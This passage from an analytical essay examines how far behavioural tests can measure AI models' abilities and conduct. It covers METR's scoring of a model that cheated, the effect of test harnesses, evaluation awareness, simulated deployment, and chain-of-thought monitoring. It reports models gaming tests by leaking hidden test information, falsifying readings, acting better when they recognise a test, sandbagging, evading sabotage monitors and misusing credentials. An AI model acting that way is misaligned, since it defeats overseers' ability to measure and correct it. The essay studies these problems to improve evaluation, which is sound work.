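| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. This assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, while counting the attempts as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

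The final answers can't reveal the cheating, because a stolen answer may be identical to an honest one. In one of METR's two examples, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In the other, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR had access to the model's chain of thought, but it doesn't explain in detail how it detected the cheating or how much it relied on the chain of thought to do so.

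Whether this evidence is behavioural depends on what counts as behaviour. The model's submissions and commands are things it did, and a tester can record them without examining its internal computations. A chain of thought is harder to classify because it is both text that the model produces and part of the process that leads to the answer. This makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, such as the description of the school method that Anthropic's researchers got from their model, but it may still leave out things that affect the answer.

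METR was reassured that OpenAI does not train its models to keep suspicious remarks out of the chain of thought, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. It adds that a later model that seems to misbehave much less may only have learnt to avoid detection. To find out, according to METR, a tester would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Testers can therefore easily enforce a rule against cheating when the record shows a model cheating openly, but a record that shows no cheating is weaker evidence that the model followed the rule.

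This rule also differs from Block's condition for intelligence. His machine is supposed to give good answers without any intelligence, whereas a model may need considerable skill to find a weakness in a test environment. METR disqualifies the attempt because the model did a different task from the intended one. What counts as a different task depends on the instructions, and METR thinks their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

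Testers can also try to make cheating impossible. The Erdős benchmark checks each proof in a separate environment that the model can't alter, and accepts it only if it proves exactly the original statement. A tester who trusts the checker doesn't need to know whether the model tried to cheat, because an invalid proof would fail. This works less well for programming tasks, where the hidden tests cover only some of what a good repair should do.

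### The model and the software around it

A benchmark score may also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

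With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it becomes too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these features raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without them, the model had to work out the game again after every move and gradually lost access to its earliest moves.

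The two harnesses differ mostly in how much the model can remember, which is closer to a resource condition than to an origin condition. Someone might object that the harness did part of the work in the second test, so Astra failed an origin condition, but the comparison with Shieber's teletype is weak. The teletype passes on somebody else's thoughts, while the harness mainly gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning. A detective who keeps her notebook solves more cases than one who has to throw most of it away, but we still credit the detective with solving them.

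According to ARC Prize, the standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can therefore mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.

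The origin condition would matter more if a harness contained somebody else's solutions. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model had made them itself. If a programmer at OpenAI had written the same three programs and put them in the harness, the programmer would deserve part of the credit. Astra's moves in the maze could be the same in both cases, so a tester would have to check what the harness already contained when the game began.

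## Testing conduct in systems that may recognise a test

A benchmark measures what a model can do. Developers also need to know how it will behave once people use it, for example whether it will obey a warning, keep to its task or admit that it has failed. To find out, they put the model in a situation where it could do something wrong and record what it does.

### Why conduct is harder to test than ability

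A driving examiner who sees a candidate park neatly between two cars knows that he can park, because nobody can fake good parking. If he keeps to the speed limit, she knows that he can do that too, but not whether he will do it alone on an empty road, since almost any driver can keep to the limit for the length of a test.

Block replaced dispositions with capacities so that a machine that pretends to be stupid would still count as intelligent. Someone testing conduct has to return to dispositions, because a system that can behave well may not be disposed to. Success in a test of ability is strong evidence of that ability, while failure may mean only that the system wasn't trying. Bad behaviour in a test of conduct is strong evidence because it shows that the system sometimes behaves that way, but good behaviour is harder to interpret.

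OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The simplest explanation is that Astra is better behaved, but it might overstep too rarely for the test to show, or it might have recognised the test.

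Shieber's limit on storage doesn't help rule out these alternatives. A machine needs an impossibly large table to fake a general capacity for conversation, but only one extra condition in its program to behave differently in one kind of situation.

### Rare cases and recognisable tests

Suppose a system acts differently in one situation in a million, and testers try 10,000 situations picked at random. The chance that they see the difference at least once is

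1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need about three million tests. If people then gave the system ten million tasks a day, it would act differently about ten times a day.

Shieber's judge would hardly care about one odd reply in a million, but a wrong action that rare may do serious harm, such as deleting a hospital's records. If only one long sequence of inputs leads to the action, as in Moore's combination lock, random testing may never find that sequence.

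The calculation assumes that the system treats tests like any other situation. Suppose it acts badly in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, neither 10,000 tests nor ten million will reveal the bad behaviour. As with Shieber's relay, repetition doesn't help, because the error isn't due to chance. The testers get a very accurate estimate of how the system behaves in tests, but they wanted to know how it behaves outside them.

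### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in several ways. In one, they gave a fresh copy of the model records of its conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. In another, they checked whether the model's chain of thought had mentioned an evaluation during the conversation. The simulated conversations in the table are real ones in which the model wrote a new final reply.

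| Source of the conversation | Copy classified it as an evaluation | Chain of thought mentioned an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% |

Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means earning a good mark without doing the intended task. The clues that revealed a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability to recognise tests in two models not made by OpenAI, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

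The two columns differ as a capacity differs from a disposition. GPT-5.2 can recognise nearly every test when asked to, but it mentions the test much less often unprompted. When it doesn't mention the test, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without writing so.

In the worst case, the model always recognises what its copy recognised, and always behaves well when it does. If it acts badly in 1 per cent of the other conversations, it would do so in about 9,500 of every million real conversations, but in only one of every million tests for scheming. Running ten thousand of those tests would have a 1 per cent chance of exposing it.

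*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) investigated how this awareness develops. Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, examined versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from a stage of training that rewarded it for completing difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported in September 2025 that awareness rose during this experimental run. According to OpenAI's March 2026 account, on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

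The training included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learnt to recognise them from practice. It also had not come to suspect alignment tests everywhere, since the rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. Its general reasoning about marking and oversight, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both alignment tests and tests of ability. They suggest that such reasoning helps earn rewards in many kinds of task.

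But the model did not behave better as it reasoned more about oversight, and in many of the tests its rate of misconduct stayed high or rose. A system can recognise that it is being tested without identifying what the tester wants.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a later OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

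The models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the test cases with real ones. Still, a tester can't correct for evaluation awareness by always assuming that a model is worse than it looks.

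Another way to study the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test and change nothing else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, using a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

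Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a larger study of ten mostly older models. The models were given everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. On average, all the models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. Neither experiment shows what a model does when it works out for itself that it is being tested, but testers have less reason to worry about test awareness if a model ignores such cues.

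### Making tests more like real use

If a model behaves differently in tests because it recognises them, testers can try to make their tests indistinguishable from real use. Test results are guaranteed to show how a system would behave in practice only if the test inputs are like those it gets in practice, and in most tests they are not. Some supporters of behavioural testing have assumed that little work is needed to meet this condition. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, argues that auditors should at least have *black-box access*, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, and claims that the results of such audits are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

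Williams and colleagues make a much better case for behavioural testing, because they take their inputs from practice:

1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with a model already in use, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model count each kind of misconduct in the replies, and use the results to forecast how common it will be.
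5. After the new model's release, count misconduct in real conversations in the same way and check the forecasts.

The worst-case model that acted badly in one in a million tests for scheming would act badly in about 95 of every 10,000 of these simulated conversations, almost exactly as often as in real use, so ordinary random sampling would work again.

When the frequency of some kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. One of them predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times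 as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to remove.

Tests are harder to make realistic when the model acts through software tools. Testers can't safely let an unreleased model send messages or change files on live systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to say which of two continuations of a programming task was the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator could consult the original project, earlier tool responses and other records, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

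That standard will have to rise, though. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistencies in tool responses, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

Rare misconduct is a more lasting difficulty. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misconduct that occur in at least about 30 in a million cases. They still consider traditional tests crucial for rare dangers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated use and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for faults. According to Infobae, these agents have found models that used other people's credentials or made up records without telling the user.

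A search of this kind can find a fault that random sampling would almost certainly miss. But if it finds nothing, the testers can't calculate how common the remaining faults might be, because they didn't sample at random. Behavioural testing is therefore good enough for many practical decisions about fairly common faults in familiar uses, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting a system where a single bad action could be disastrous.

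### Looking inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued early on that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. With *white-box access*, an auditor can also read and change a model's internal activity.

Anthropic used this kind of access to test its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model) quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity that represented being in a test, and suppressed them during automated audits. When they suppressed one pattern, which distinguished tests from conversations, the model misbehaved moderately more often and mentioned being in a test less often. Suppressing the other patterns, or randomly chosen ones, had much smaller effects.

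This is good evidence that recognising a test had improved the model's behaviour. It also gives testers some idea of how the model would behave if it didn't recognise a test, which they can't learn by repeating one it recognises. The estimate is rough because suppressing a pattern may affect more than awareness, and the model may recognise tests in other ways.

Audits of Anthropic's later models show why it is hard to rely on internal evidence alone. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit records, and a judge model scored how strongly the evidence connected awareness of a test to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the records scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

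cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair. Hsu and Arnesen found that models aware of a test can behave worse than usual, so a score of 43 per cent doesn't tell a reader whether to trust the model more or less than its audit results suggest. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the awareness, or vary what the model believes, and see what it does.

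According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in a 2026 risk report that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Most of the evaluators in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 were models from the same family, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

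These doubts support the view that researchers can't yet use interpretability alone to decide whether a model is safe to release. When researchers traced how a model adds 36 and 59, they could compare what they found with known methods of addition. They have no such standard for identifying a model's belief that it is being tested. They could create one by training a model to behave badly in a situation known only to its makers, then seeing whether other researchers can find the fault from its internal activity.

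In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of how its models had behaved. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This doesn't show that internal evidence is useless.

Outside evaluators have had even less internal evidence. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access that one of them, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, obtained in November 2026. From early December, its staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests. They would see raw chains of thought, many records of earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI used only internally.

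Transluce stresses that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full findings. The announced terms are an advance on questioning a finished product from outside, but they do not mention the access to models' internal activity that Anthropic's experiment required.

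Evaluators also need access to the right version of a model. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, not the one that Anthropic released. Later training can make an ability test out of date, but it can change conduct even more abruptly. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests checks whether a model that records readings above a permitted limit will falsify them. Late in its training on difficult tasks, o3 misbehaved 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the version that OpenAI released.

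### Written reasoning as evidence

The models' chains of thought were the most revealing material Transluce obtained. How far a tester can trust them depends on whether the model needs to write down its reasoning.

A model that has to multiply two long numbers in stages may write down each intermediate result and use it to calculate the next. The text is then part of the process, so an examiner can learn from it how the model got the answer, and changing one of the figures may change the answer too. But if a model can reach its answer without writing anything, the working it writes may not show how it got there, and may leave out whatever influenced the answer.

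A remark that reveals misconduct is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of such a remark. For example, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned being in an evaluation less often than Opus 4.5 had. Further analysis, some of it internal, suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without writing that it had done so, so the drop in mentions was not good evidence that its tests were more realistic.

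The test with the falsified readings leaves a similar question open. Misconduct almost disappeared, while written reasoning about marking and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model may have learnt to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learnt not to write such reasoning down, and the figures fit both explanations. Misconduct and this kind of reasoning did not always fall together. In a test with an impossible programming task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

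Even when a model writes down its reasoning, a reader may not understand it. During training, o3 began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers noticed only after reading many samples by hand. A search for the word "test" would have missed these passages.

Developers still rely on written reasoning because it is easy to read and often informative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. A year later, OpenAI's own results supported the view that it is fragile.

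OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's *monitorability* is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The system card, quoted in *Astra is Hard to Monitor*, explains that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misconduct. Astra also has more control over what it writes there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks.

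OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid the monitors. They show what the model is able to do, and the company's other tests suggest that Astra is less disposed than Sol to break safety and security rules. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A possible reason is that a model has less freedom over what it writes when it needs the text to work out its answer.

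But the capacity still matters to anyone who uses the monitors to measure the disposition. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. If one model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80 per cent of the cases, there will be 80 flags. If the next model also misbehaves 100 times but the monitor catches only 40 per cent, the number of flags will halve to 40 even though the conduct has not improved.

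There is no evidence that the monitor's success rate fell by this much for Astra. Monitors can also look at what a model does, and an unauthorised deletion leaves a trace whether or not the model wrote about it first. But to treat fewer flags as better conduct, a tester has to know what share of each model's misconduct the monitor catches. She can estimate that share only from cases of misconduct she has learnt of in some other way. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.
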